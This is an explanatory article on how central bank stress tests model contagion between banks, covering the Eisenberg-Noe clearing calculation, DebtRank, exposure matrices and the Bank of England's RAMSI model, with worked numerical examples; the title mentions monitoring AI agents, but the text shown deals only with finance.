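# Network contagion modules in central bank stress tests, and whether they offer a template for monitoring AI agents

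## What is a network contagion module, and why did central banks want one after 2008?

A network contagion module is the part of a bank stress test that estimates the losses banks would pass to one another in a crisis. A stress test estimates what a severe but plausible scenario would do to a bank or a banking system. Most of the test estimates what a recession or a market crash would cost each bank directly. The contagion module then estimates which of the damaged banks could not repay the others, what they would have to sell, and which lenders would pull out. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) developed these modules in the years around the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

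### One bank on paper

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns on one side and where the money came from on the other. A fictional Bank A has assets worth 100, funded by 80 from depositors, 15 in loans from other banks, and 5 from shareholders. That 5 is the bank's capital, which is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, not a reserve of cash. Losses reduce capital first, so once Bank A has lost 5, its shareholders have nothing left, and any further loss falls on its depositors and the other banks that lent to it.

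A government bond is much less likely to default than a loan to a restaurant, so supervisors give each kind of asset a risk weight before adding up the assets and dividing capital by the total. The weights below are round numbers for illustration.

| What Bank A owns | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to businesses | 28 | 100% | 28 |
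| Loans to other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Cash | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

Capital of 5 against risk-weighted assets of 50 gives a capital ratio of 10%. Supervisors most closely watch the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio. It counts only the highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

Contagion enters through the third row of the table. Banks lend to each other because on any given day some have spare cash and others are short. An interbank loan appears on two balance sheets, as an asset of the lender and a debt of the borrower, so if the borrower fails, the lender's assets shrink even if its own customers all pay on time. How much they shrink depends on the loss given default, the share of the claim that the lender never gets back. Bank A also owes 15 to other banks, so they could lose money if it fails. Most contagion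 modules use an exposure matrix, a table of how much each bank stands to lose if each of the others fails.

These ties were extensive before the crisis. In his speech *Financial system risks in the UK* (July 2006), John Gieve, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that fifteen institutions accounted for over 70% of lending in the British interbank market. He put the major UK banks' large exposures to the main foreign-owned financial groups at almost two-thirds of their core capital.

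### What a stress test does, and where the second round begins

A stress test estimates what an imaginary disaster would do to a balance sheet like Bank A's. *Models of Financial Stability and Their Application in Stress Tests* (Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure for a single bank. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. The supervisor or the bank then estimates the scenario's effect on each class of asset. For loans, the estimated loss is usually the probability that borrowers default, multiplied by the amount they owe and by the loss given default. The supervisor compares the resulting capital ratio with a minimum called the hurdle rate, and can order a bank that falls short to raise more capital.

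Suppose one in ten of Bank A's business borrowers defaults in the scenario and the bank loses 70% of what they owe. The loss is 28 × 0.10 × 0.70, or about 2. Capital falls to 3, risk-weighted assets fall to 48, and the capital ratio drops from 10% to a little over 6%, so Bank A passes if the hurdle rate is 4%.

But the same recession has caused Bank B to fail, and Bank A had lent it 4. (Supervisors would not let a real bank lend so much of its capital to one borrower; the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.) Bank A recovers half and loses 2, which leaves it with capital of 1 and a ratio of about 2%. Bank B's administrators then sell its government bonds in a hurry, and the price drops by a tenth. Bank A holds 20 of the same bonds at market value, so it loses another 2. Its capital is now minus 1, which makes it insolvent even though it passed the test.

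The 2 that Bank A lost on its business customers is a first-round loss, meaning a loss from the scenario itself. The 4 that followed are second-round losses, which come from the failures and reactions of other firms. A microprudential test, which assesses the soundness of a single firm, ends with the first round. A macroprudential test assesses the whole system, and according to Aymanns and colleagues, it is macroprudential because it includes the feedback between institutions. Running the single-bank test on every bank in the country and adding up the results would leave out that feedback.

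Stress tests also differ in who runs the models. In a top-down test, the authority runs its own model on data about all the banks. In a bottom-up test, each bank runs the authority's scenario, or one of its own, through its own models. Banks know their own books better than the authority does. But they tend to model even a severe recession as if it were happening to them alone, as Jenkinson, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, pointed out in *Developing a Framework for Stress Testing of Financial Stability Risks* (2007). Each bank assumes it could protect itself by selling assets or cutting lending, without considering what happens if all its rivals try to do the same. A contagion module therefore more or less has to be top-down, since no bank can see what its competitors owe one another.

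Trouble passes between banks through four main channels:

- Losses on claims: a bank that cannot repay leaves its creditors with less than it owes them, and the shortfall may bring some of them down as well.
- Fire sales: a bank that has to sell in a hurry pushes down the price of what it sells, and everyone who holds the same asset takes a loss.
- Withdrawal of funding: lenders who are nervous or short of cash themselves refuse to renew their loans, and a bank that loses its long-term lenders has to borrow for shorter and shorter periods, a spiral that Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues, in *Liquidity risk, cash-flow constraints and systemic feedbacks*, built into a model.
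- Loss of confidence: depositors and investors who have just watched one bank fail run from others that look like it, whether or not those banks had any dealings with it.

The channels reinforce each other. A bank that loses funding sells bonds to raise cash, which lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold them. Aymanns and colleagues cite work on Austrian interbank data in which the expected size of a chain of failures, once one had started, could be orders of magnitude larger when fire sales operated alongside losses on claims. A model with only one channel may therefore miss most of the damage, which is the main argument for modelling the channels together.

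### What the tests of 2007 left out

Before 2008, banks ran stress tests for their own purposes, and the IMF had used them for years to examine whole countries. The Bank of England published the results of its own top-down tests in its *Financial Stability Report*, and in July 2007 Jenkinson described what those tests covered and left out. The Bank ran a scenario through a model of the economy, estimated credit and trading losses, and compared those losses with the banks' profits and capital. For each of six scenarios, including a household debt crisis and severe trouble at a large international financial group, it could quantify some channels, such as defaults by British companies or a rise in the cost of funding. It had not quantified, for any of the six, the drying-up of markets when everyone sells at once or the damage that weakened banks do to the wider economy. The framework also left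 out the contagion that would follow the default of a major bank.

As a result, an extreme scenario came out as a scaled-up version of a moderate one, which Jenkinson thought was a serious problem. Doubling the depth of the recession roughly doubled the losses without ever reaching a tipping point, even though financial crises consist largely of tipping points.

The gap was already known. A year earlier Gieve had argued that a more connected system might have fewer but worse crises, because the links that spread small losses harmlessly would spread a large one throughout the system. He had called for more work on system-wide stress tests and suggested that firms test themselves against a common set of scenarios.

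### What the crisis showed

In August 2007, a month after Jenkinson's speech, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs told the *Financial Times* that his firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On the usual assumptions, such a move should not happen even once in the life of the universe. Andrew Haldane, Jenkinson's successor, repeated the remark in a February 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, and gave the simpler explanation that the model was wrong. He suggested that 2008 might be remembered as "the year stress-testing failed".

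Only one of Haldane's three causes concerns networks. He argued that to judge the risk of lending to a bank, a lender must know whom that bank has lent to, as well as the bank itself. Understanding the full consequences of the failure of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, in September 2008 would have required a map of the entire financial system, which not even the authorities had. Haldane roughly estimated how much risk is missed by looking at banks in isolation, using value at risk, a standard estimate of the loss that a firm should rarely exceed. When he recalculated it for the major UK banks assuming that other institutions were in trouble at the same time, the median figure rose by around 40%.

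His other two causes were short memories and bad incentives. Regulators required banks to test against a "1-in-25-year" stress, and in 2007 the benchmark for this was the worst year for British growth in the previous quarter-century, a fall of 1.4%. The average 1-in-25-year fall since 1857 was 3.8%. When officials at a pre-crisis seminar asked why the banks' own stresses were so mild, one banker answered that nobody had any reason to run a severe one, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the state would rescue the bank anyway. A contagion module fixes neither problem, since there may be very little contagion to compute if the scenario is too mild to make the first bank fail.

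Two failures in particular shaped what the modellers did next. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets and was in trouble as soon as that funding dried up in 2007. The Independent reported that the Bank of England concluded regulators had focused on capital and neglected liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it. The Bank added, with some justice, that it had pointed out most of the ingredients of the crisis in advance, though few people had predicted that they would combine with such force. Lehman's collapse then showed the full force of that combination. Alessandri, Gai and colleagues (2009) judged in *Towards a Framework for Quantifying Systemic Stability* that the direct costs of the bankruptcy were real, but that contagion arguably moved the banking system from a precarious yet possibly sustainable state into a full-blown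 crisis. Investment Executive reported that, after Lehman, the Bank called for a fundamental rethink of systemic risk.

### What the Bank of England asked for

The Bank of England had wanted a better model before the 2008 crisis. In July 2007, Jenkinson described a planned "suite of models" in which losses on interbank loans, falling asset prices and funding trouble would interact in a network of banks. Aikman, Alessandri and colleagues (2009), in *Funding liquidity risk in a quantitative model of systemic stability*, recalled that senior policymakers at the Bank had for some time wanted an integrated approach to systemic risk, meaning a single model that would trace a shock from the economy to the banks, from one bank to another and, eventually, back to the economy. Alessandri and colleagues wrote that central banks had long had formal models for setting interest rates, while their reports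 on financial stability too often resembled "a laundry list of things that could go wrong".

The crisis made this work more urgent and showed that the list of contagion channels was incomplete. The prototype that Alessandri and colleagues built left out the withdrawal of funding. Aikman and colleagues added it, using the failure of Northern Rock and other episodes to set the point at which lenders withdraw. Haldane included assessing second-round effects in his five-point plan for reforming stress tests. Besides a model, he wanted the authorities to collect the banks' results and planned reactions, work out how those reactions would affect everyone else, and send the banks a revised scenario, in something between a stress test and a war game.

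Both ideas, the network model and the war game, run through what followed.

- 2006: Austria's central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank, described its Systemic Risk Monitor, which joined models of credit and market losses to a network of interbank claims and looked one quarter ahead. The Dutch central bank tried a test in which it altered the scenario after hearing how firms would respond.
- 2009: The US authorities tested the 19 largest American banks in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, to find out how much capital each would need, and European supervisors ran the first EU-wide test. The Bank of England published the first papers on RAMSI, its Risk Assessment Model for Systemic Institutions.
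- 2010: The IMF published a framework by Espinosa-Vega and Solé for simulating how credit and funding shocks travel across borders.
- 2011: The European Banking Authority took over the EU-wide tests, whose credibility had suffered.
- 2013–2014: The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the system as a whole, called for regular stress tests of UK banks, and these began in 2014.
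- 2022: Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) described a system-wide model that traces second-round effects through a network of loans and securities holdings.
- 2023–2024: The Bank of England ran its system-wide exploratory scenario, a test of about 50 firms by the count of FIN's *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024), including insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds as well as banks. It examined how their actions together could amplify a market shock, and the Bank of England (2024) called it the first exercise of its kind in the world.
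- 2025–2026: The Bank took up a second exercise of this type, on private markets, where funds lend to and invest in companies away from public exchanges. At the ECB, a stress-test specialist was still listing the links between banks and other financial firms, and the two-way traffic between losses and cash shortages, among the gaps in current practice (Hałaj, in *Systemic Risk in Finance*, a lecture of 2026).

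## How does a module work out which banks fail after the first one?

Most contagion modules run a loop. The modeller starts from the exposure matrix, makes one or more banks fail, assigns the losses to their creditors, and checks whether any creditor has now failed too. If so, the loop repeats. The hard part is deciding how much each creditor loses, because that choice can determine whether the same first failure stops at one bank or brings down every bank in the system.

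### The loop, step by step

1. Write down each bank's capital and the exposure matrix. In a full stress test, the capital figure is whatever the first-round losses have left.
2. Apply a shock. This can be the scenario itself, or the assumed failure of a single bank, which the modeller repeats for each bank in turn to see whose failure does the most damage.
3. Mark as failed every bank whose capital has dropped to the threshold, usually zero.
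4. Work out what each creditor loses on its claims on the newly failed banks, and subtract that from its capital.
5. Look for new failures. If there are any, go back to step 4. If there are none, stop.

With ten banks, the loop can run for at most ten rounds, because each extra round needs a new failure. The threshold in step 3 is a simplification. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, treat insolvency as only a proxy for default. A loop that checks only capital would have missed Northern Rock, whose problem was funding.

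Three new fictional banks will do for an example. Each row shows a lender.

| Lender | Capital | Has lent to A | Has lent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 0 |
| B | 6 | 10 | – |
| C | 10 | 5 | 12 |

Nobody has lent anything to C. Bank A now loses 5 on its business loans, 1 more than its capital, so it fails.

### A fixed loss on every claim

The simplest rule applies the same loss given default to every claim on a failed bank:

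loss to a creditor in each round = loss given default × its claims on the banks that have just failed

*Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018), a review of ways to estimate who has lent to whom, gives the rule that a creditor fails in turn if its loss from another bank's failure exceeds its capital.

At a loss given default of 40%, B loses 4 on its loan to A and has 2 left. C loses 2 and has 8 left. Both survive, and the loop stops after one round.

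At 60%, B loses 6, which is all its capital. C loses 3 and has 7 left. In the next round C loses 60% of the 12 it lent to B, or 7.2, which takes it to minus 0.2. All three banks have failed, although C, the largest lender, had twice as much capital as A lost. (B's loss exactly equals its capital, so the result at 60% depends on whether a bank with zero capital has failed. Bardoscia and colleagues count it as failed. At 61% the question disappears.)

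The rule's weakness is that the percentage doesn't depend on the failed bank's own accounts. A was short by only 1, yet its creditors lose 6 between them at the lower rate and 9 at the higher one. Legal costs, hurried sales or a freeze on payments might well destroy that much value, but the modeller assumes the loss without modelling its cause. The best defence of a high rate is that administrators may take years to recover the money, and a creditor can fail in the meantime. Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the network*, assume that interbank lenders recover nothing, which they consider realistic in the short run.

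### Letting each failed bank pay what it can

A more careful calculation derives the loss from the failed bank's balance sheet. The difficulty is that what one bank can pay depends on what the others pay it, and their payments may depend on its own. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved for all the payments at once. They looked for a "clearing payment vector", which is a list with one payment for each bank, such that every bank either pays its debts in full or hands over everything it has:

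pᵢ = min( dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is what bank i pays the other banks, dᵢ is what it owes them, eᵢ is what it has from outside the network, and sⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's interbank debt owed to bank i. The sum is the money bank i receives from other banks.

The formula treats all of a bank's creditors alike. A 1999 draft of the paper, attached to a US Securities and Exchange Commission memo (Bleicher, 2010, *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*), sketches how to pay senior creditors first and share the rest among the others. In its example, depositors are paid first, so eᵢ becomes the outside assets a bank has left after paying them.

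Suppose A had total assets of 100 before its loss and B has 80. A had capital of 4, so it owed 96, of which 15 was to B and C and 81 to depositors. After the loss, A has assets of 95. Depositors take their 81 first, which leaves 14 for the 15 owed to B and C, so each gets about 93% of its money back. B loses 0.67 and C loses 0.33, so only A fails.

Those two losses add up to 1, the amount by which A fell short. A's shareholders absorbed the first 4 of its loss and its creditors the last 1. The 1999 draft contains a proof that, in general, if a bank has less to pay out, total payments fall by no more than the original shortfall. This kind of clearing calculation can therefore redistribute losses but not add to them. For B to fail, A would have to lose 13, more than three times its capital.

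Eisenberg and Noe also supplied a fast way to find the answer. Their method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full and identifies the banks that could not. It then holds the other banks at full payment, calculates what the defaulters can pay, and checks whether the reduced payments make any other bank default. These steps repeat until no new bank defaults. Banks that fail in the first pass are insolvent whatever happens to the others. Those that fail in the second would have survived if the first group had paid in full.

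A set of payments that balances the books always exists, and under mild conditions there is only one. The 1999 draft gives an example where those conditions fail, in which two banks have no cash and each owes the other 1. The books balance if both pay in full, but also if both pay half or nothing. If one bank has a single cent in cash, only full payment works. The method has a practical precedent. After the crash of Kuwait's al-Manakh stock market, the monetary authorities resolved the debts by solving an optimisation problem that yields the same payments.

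### Adding the cost of bankruptcy

Real bankruptcies destroy value, and Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and rescue in an interbank network*, added that to the clearing calculation by charging a bank for having to call in its loans when it fails. In the simple version used here, a failing bank loses a fraction c of whatever assets it has left:

payment to other banks = (1 − c) × remaining assets − deposits, or nothing if that is negative

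If c is 10%, A's remaining 95 shrinks to 85.5. Depositors still take 81, which leaves 4.5 for the two banks, or 30% of what A owes them. B gets back 3 of its 10 and loses 7, more than its capital of 6, so it fails. C loses 3.5 on its loan to A.

B's assets have dropped from 80 to 73, and bankruptcy costs cut them to 65.7. B owed 62 to depositors and 12 to C. Depositors are paid first, which leaves 3.7 for C, a loss of 8.3. C also lost 3.5 when A failed, so its losses total 11.8, and it fails as well.

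Because depositors are paid first, the other banks bear the whole 10% cost, which becomes a 70% loss on their claims. The result is also very sensitive to the size of this cost. At 8%, B loses 5.7 and narrowly survives, so one bank fails instead of three.

Bankruptcy costs also bring back the problem of several answers, even when banks have some outside assets. Suppose two banks owe each other 10, each has 2 from elsewhere, and failure destroys half of a bank's assets. If both pay in full, each has 12 and can pay the 10 it owes. But if each receives only 2 from the other, each has 4, fails, loses half and pays out 2, so this outcome is consistent too. Rogers and Veraart found that one of the possible answers always has the highest payments, and that a modeller can reach it by starting from full payment and letting banks fail in succession until only solvent ones remain. This loop therefore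 gives the most favourable consistent outcome. The system might not end up there in a panic, when banks expect the worst of one another.

### Writing down claims before anyone fails

In the calculations so far, a bank harms its creditors only once it has lost all its capital. But a loan to a bank that has lost most of its capital is already worth less, because the bank is less likely to repay it, and a lender that values its loans at market prices must record the loss straight away. Battiston and colleagues cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the crisis came from such revaluations and only a third from defaults.

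DebtRank, which Battiston and others introduced in 2012, builds this in. It measures each bank's distress as h, the share of its original capital that it has lost, from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (failed). When a borrower's h rises, its lenders mark down their loans in proportion:

new hᵢ = min( 1 , old hᵢ + L × Σⱼ (claim of i on j ÷ capital of i) × latest rise in hⱼ )

L is the loss given default, and the capital in the formula is each bank's initial capital. Bardoscia and colleagues, who derived the rule from balance-sheet accounting, leave L out, which amounts to setting it at 100%.

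If A loses 2 instead of 5, it still has 2 of its 4 in capital and does not fail, so a default-only calculation would find no contagion. But A's h is 0.5. With L at 60%, B marks its loan of 10 down by 30%, losing 3, which is half its capital. C marks down its loan to A by 1.5 and, because B is now in distress too, its loan to B by 3.6, for a total of 5.1. No bank has defaulted, but the initial loss of 2 has grown to 10.1 across the three banks, half of all the capital in the system.

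| Rule | A's first loss | B's capital afterwards | C's capital afterwards | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss of 40% | 5 | 2 | 8 | A |
| Fixed loss of 60% | 5 | 0 | −0.2 | A, B, C |
| Clearing, no bankruptcy costs | 5 | 5.3 | 9.7 | A |
| Clearing, bankruptcy costs of 10% | 5 | −1 | −1.8 | A, B, C |
| Revaluation at 40% | 5 | 2 | 4.8 | A |
| Revaluation at 60% | 2 | 3 | 4.9 | nobody |
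| Revaluation at 100% | 2 | 1 | −2.5 | C |

(The figures for clearing with bankruptcy costs leave out the costs of B's and C's own failures.) The last row is odd because C fails even though it began with the most capital and neither of its borrowers has failed. This result depends heavily on the assumption that write-downs are proportional. Even at 60%, B writes off nearly a third of a loan to a bank that is still paying its debts. Battiston and colleagues acknowledge that the true relationship is probably S-shaped, with small losses of capital barely affecting the value of a bank's debts and very large ones wiping it out. They use a straight line to approximate the middle of that curve. Estimating the real curve would require data on default probabilities and recoveries, which they leave to later work.

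Researchers also disagree about how to handle loops. If A has lent to B, B to C, and C to A, a loss can come back to where it started. In the original DebtRank, each bank passes on distress only once, because Battiston and colleagues find it hard to say what the same distress going round twice would mean economically. As a result, later shocks go no further, even when they are larger. In the example, C loses 1.5 first and 3.6 afterwards, so a fourth bank that had lent to C would mark down its loan for the 1.5 and ignore the 3.6. Bardoscia and colleagues instead let a bank keep passing on losses until it fails, but only the new part each time, so no loss is counted twice. On European data, their total losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times those from the original method. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) nonetheless keeps the original, partly because it is more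 widely used and partly because losses in a network with loops can in principle circulate forever.

Whether losses die down as they pass between banks depends on how much the banks have lent one another relative to their capital. Suppose two banks have each lent the other 1.2 times their own capital, and each marks down its loan by the same percentage as the borrower's capital falls. If the first loses 1% of its capital, the second loses 1.2%, which costs the first another 1.44%, and so on until one of them fails. If the loans were 0.8 times capital, each loss would be smaller than the last. Bardoscia and colleagues generalise this to any number of banks. They divide each entry in the exposure matrix by the lender's capital and compute the largest eigenvalue of the result, which is the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink each round. If it is above 1, any shock, however small,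 ends in at least one default. They suggest that regulators could track this number over time.

In a DebtRank test of 183 listed European banks for 2008 to 2013, contagion multiplied the initial loss by about three in normal periods and six in the crisis. The initial shock was a 0.5% fall in the value of everything the banks held outside the interbank market. The test assumed 100% write-downs and used an estimated exposure matrix, so the multiples are a better guide to the change between years than to the losses a real shock would cause. DebtRank also has trouble with the tipping points that Jenkinson found missing from the Bank of England's tests of 2007. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) finds that, in the original DebtRank, two institutions failing together cause no more loss than the sum of their separate failures. The model's only nonlinear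 parts are the cap on each bank's loss and the rule that each bank passes on distress only once, and both reduce losses.

The IMF's simulations include withdrawals of funding as well as cascades of defaults. The Bank of England's RAMSI model has its own settings for the cost of failure, and the Bank later also measured revaluation losses.

### Where the exposure matrix comes from

All these rules need an exposure matrix. It is usually built from regulatory reports of large exposures, in which each bank lists its biggest claims on single borrowers. These reports omit loans too small to report, and they may not cover foreign lenders that report to another regulator. Outside researchers generally have less data, because individual exposures are confidential. From published accounts, they can see each bank's total lending to, and borrowing from, other banks.

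For the three banks above, the totals would be enough. B can only have lent its 10 to A, since C has borrowed nothing, and the rest follows by subtraction. For 183 banks there are 33,306 possible loans and 366 known totals, and an enormous number of matrices would fit. So modellers need an extra assumption about what the network looks like:

- Maximum entropy spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow, so that nearly everyone lends a little to everyone else.
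- Minimum density goes to the other extreme and looks for the fewest loans that could produce the totals.
- A fitness model draws links at random, with larger lenders and borrowers more likely to be connected.

Battiston and colleagues used a fitness model and assumed that about 5% of the possible links exist, based on studies of real interbank markets. They then had to estimate the amount lent across each link. A common method, called RAS, starts from a guess, scales each row to add up to that bank's known lending, and then scales each column to match known borrowing. Scaling the columns changes the row totals, so the two steps are repeated until both sets of totals match. Battiston and colleagues produced 100 such networks for each year, ran the stress test on all of them and reported the median.

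The same techniques can fill the gaps in a supervisor's matrix, where most of the large entries are already known.

### Why one failure so rarely spreads in default-only models

The loans in the example are unrealistically large. B has lent A more than its entire capital, and C has done the same with B. Regulators want a bank to keep its largest single exposure well below its capital. If no claim is as large as the lender's capital, no single failure can bring down a healthy lender, even if the lender recovers nothing. As Battiston and colleagues point out, at least two of a bank's borrowers have to fail before it does, so most tests that start with one default and count only defaults find no others.

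Suppose the banks obey the rule, with B lending A 5 instead of 10 and C lending B 8 instead of 12, and creditors recover nothing. When A fails, B loses 5 and has 1 left, C loses 5 and has 5 left, and the cascade stops. But if a recession has already cost B 2, B enters the same cascade with capital of 4, loses 5 and fails. C then loses 5 on A and 8 on B, more than its capital of 10, and fails too. All three banks fail even though none broke the limit at the start. It therefore matters that the loop in a stress test uses capital after the first-round losses, because starting from healthy balance sheets almost guarantees a reassuring result. Fire sales can have the same effect as the recession by weakening many lenders at once.

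Upper (2007), in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, surveyed the simulations that central banks and others had run before the crisis and reached a similar conclusion. Contagious defaults looked unlikely, though he could not rule them out in every country, and if they did happen, they could cause a substantial part of the banking system to fail.

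A limit on the size of single loans gives much less protection when lenders write down claims before default, because the risk then depends on the total a bank has lent. A bank that lends a fifth of its capital to each of ten others stays within such a limit but has lent twice its capital. If every bank did the same and marked down each loan by the same percentage as the borrower's capital had fallen, the eigenvalue that Bardoscia and colleagues propose to track would be 2, and even the smallest shock would grow until a bank failed.

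## How did the Bank of England's RAMSI model work, and what did its contagion loop show?

RAMSI, the Risk Assessment Model for Systemic Institutions, combined first-round losses, funding trouble and contagion in a single model of the largest banks in Britain. Each quarter, it estimated how the economy had affected each bank and checked whether any had failed. If one had, a loop worked out whether that failure would bring down others. In the prototype, every simulation in which a bank failed for reasons other than contagion ended with at least three failures. In the stress test that Bank of England staff ran for the IMF in 2011, no bank failed, so the loop never started.

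The model has three published versions. Alessandri and colleagues built the prototype, Aikman and colleagues expanded it and added funding problems, and Burrows, Learmonth and McKeown (2012), in *RAMSI*, described the version used for the IMF test.

| | Prototype (2009) | Working paper (2009) | 2012 version, in the IMF test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of balance sheets | end-2005 | end-2007 | end-2010 |
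| Banks | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Economic variables | 12 | 24 | 26 |
| Runs | 1,000 random | 500 random | a baseline and three stress scenarios |
| Horizon | three years | three years | five years |
| A bank fails when | its Tier 1 ratio drops below 4% | it scores 35 points for funding stress | its capital ratio or its funding score crosses a threshold |

The Tier 1 ratio is an older and slightly broader measure than the CET1 ratio. Most of what follows describes the working-paper version, which has the fullest contagion loop.

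### From the economy to a bank's credit rating

The working paper's balance sheets had about 650 entries for each bank, covering some 400 kinds of asset and 250 kinds of liability. Aikman and colleagues divided these further by when each item fell due and when its interest rate could next change. Most of the figures came from published accounts and some from regulatory returns. Where neither source had a figure, Aikman and colleagues used rules of thumb, based for example on what they knew of similar banks.

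In each simulated quarter, a statistical model first forecasts the 24 variables, among them British output, unemployment, interest rates and house prices, from their values in the two previous quarters. It then adds random shocks drawn from a normal distribution. Nothing else in the model is random, so if two runs have the same economy, the same banks fail. Aikman and colleagues chose this design so they could trace every outcome to its economic cause, but it leaves out other kinds of bad luck, such as a large fraud. One variable, the spread that banks pay above the safe interest rate when they borrow from each other, follows a fixed path taken from market prices because the statistical model forecast it badly.

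The economy then determines credit losses. More mortgage borrowers default when unemployment rises or interest payments take more of their income, and fewer default when they have more equity in their homes. House prices determine how much the bank loses on each default. Each bank's loss rate is the economy-wide rate, adjusted for its own record. The equations were rough, and the one for mortgages explained only about half of the rise in arrears in the early 1990s. The model also treated every loan book as a very large number of tiny loans, so no single borrower's default could hurt a bank. Aikman and colleagues thought this probably made the range of credit losses too narrow.

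The model next calculates banks' income. A bank can change the interest rate on a loan only when the contract allows it, so a jump in its own borrowing costs reduces its profits until it can raise its loan rates. Fees and similar income made up just under half of British banks' operating income in 2007. The British data were too limited to estimate how this income responds to economic growth, so Aikman and colleagues used data on more than 7,000 American banks. They found that an extra percentage point of economic growth initially added 2.7 points to the growth of this income.

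RAMSI's weak point was trading income. The model assumed that each bank earned what its portfolio would have earned at 2007 rates, although trading losses had been central to the crisis then under way. RAMSI's developers wrote of this part of the balance sheet that "no systemic risk model can credibly ignore it" and planned to add it in the next version. The model adds any income left after costs, credit losses, tax and dividends to a bank's capital, and subtracts any shortfall.

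The model then gives each bank a credit rating. Aikman and colleagues estimated the formula from Moody's ratings of 293 banks in 33 countries. Profitable banks with a large share of lending and low costs get better ratings, and ratings worsen when credit losses take up a larger share of a bank's interest income. The researchers used bond-market data to convert each rating into a borrowing cost. A downgrade makes borrowing more expensive, which lowers profits and makes another downgrade more likely. In the 500 runs, only banks that defaulted were downgraded by two notches.

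### How many points before a bank fails?

Higher borrowing costs can weaken a bank gradually, but a funding crisis is sudden. Lenders who have been asking for a little more interest each month may one day stop lending at any price, and they may do so while the bank still has plenty of capital. Crises of this kind had been too rare in rich countries for Aikman and colleagues to estimate a formula. They built a points system instead, and called it simple, transparent and subjective. A bank collects points on eight indicators:

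- Solvency: its expected future Tier 1 ratio.
- Liquidity: how far its short-term borrowing from markets outruns the assets that will soon turn into cash, and how much it relies on market funding altogether.
- Confidence: a recent unexpected loss, its similarity to a bank already in trouble, the interbank spread, a fall in the stock market, and weak economic growth.

The three groups carry roughly equal weight. A bank can reach the danger level through an extreme score in one group or moderate scores in several.

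In the full design, a bank that reaches 25 points can no longer borrow long-term without collateral. It can still borrow for short periods, but relying on short-term loans adds points on the liquidity indicators, which moves it closer to the next threshold. At 35 points, the short-term market closes to it as well. Aikman and colleagues ran a simpler version that ignored the 25-point threshold, replaced the expected Tier 1 ratio with the current one, dropped the indicator for unexpected losses, and treated any bank that reached 35 points as having defaulted.

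They tested the scoring on past crises, including the run on Continental Illinois, an American bank. Continental lost access to longer-term domestic funding in July 1982, after the failure of Penn Square, a much smaller bank where many of its speculative energy loans had originated. In the reconstruction, Continental already has a high score for reliance on market funds. Points for its similarity to Penn Square and for an unexpected loss take it past the first threshold. Two years of heavier short-term borrowing add to its score. The Latin American debt crisis then raises doubts about its solvency, and it is past the second threshold by May 1984, when lenders around the world ran from the bank.

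The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because case studies like this one also guided the choice of weights. Better evidence would come from a crisis that was not used to choose them, or from a list of banks that scored over 35 and survived. Aikman and colleagues planned to study survivors, including Lehman Brothers in 1998 and Société Générale after its trading fraud, and said they would publish the weights in full once that work was done.

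### What one failure does to the other banks

A bank that reaches 35 points loses 10% of its remaining assets at once. The 10% comes from a 1991 estimate by James of the direct costs of bank failures, and covers legal fees, redundancy payments and the value lost with the bank's staff and its relationships with borrowers. This loss matters a great deal because banks in the model often fail while they still have capital. If lenders shut out the fictional Bank A while its capital of 5 is intact, the bankruptcy cost reduces its assets from 100 to 90. Depositors, who are paid first in the prototype, take 80. The other banks get 10 of the 15 they are owed, so they lose a third of their money even though Bank A was solvent before the bankruptcy cost.

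The damage then spreads in three ways, beginning with a fire sale. The failed bank sells all the securities that it holds as available for sale, and the price of each kind falls according to this formula:

new price = old price × (2 − eˣ), or zero if that is negative

where x = θ × amount sold ÷ depth of the market

Market depth measures how much trading the market can absorb in normal times, and an economic shock can reduce it. The constant θ stands for frictions such as the time needed to find a buyer. Other banks that hold the same kind of security mark down their holdings to the new price.

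Aikman and colleagues had little evidence for setting market depth. When hedge funds rapidly sold about 5% of all American convertible bonds in 2005, the price fell by at most 2.7%. Forced sales by American mutual funds had lowered share prices by about 2.2% on average. They could not reliably scale either case to a failing British bank, so they also used their own judgement of what a fire sale might plausibly do to other banks' capital. They set market depth so that, if the bank with the largest holdings sold them all, prices would fall by 2% for shares, 4% for corporate bonds and 5% for asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities.

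In the formula, the price falls more than proportionally as sales grow, but the effect is slight at first. If a sale of corporate bonds lowers the price by 4%, a sale twice as large lowers it by 8.2%, and one ten times as large lowers it by 48%. The first few failures therefore lower prices almost in proportion to the amount sold.

RAMSI calculated losses on loans between banks from a matrix of exposures among the major British banks, some smaller ones and a selection of large international financial groups. In the prototype, the smaller banks and international groups could not fail because of the economy, but they could fail because others had failed, and pass the losses on. Staff used maximum entropy to fill gaps in the regulatory reports, keeping each estimated loan below the size at which a bank would have had to report it. They assigned any remainder to an imaginary sector that never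 defaults. The Eisenberg–Noe clearing calculation then determined what each failed bank could repay. The matrix stayed fixed for the three years, so the model did not include banks cutting off lending to a bank that looked weak.

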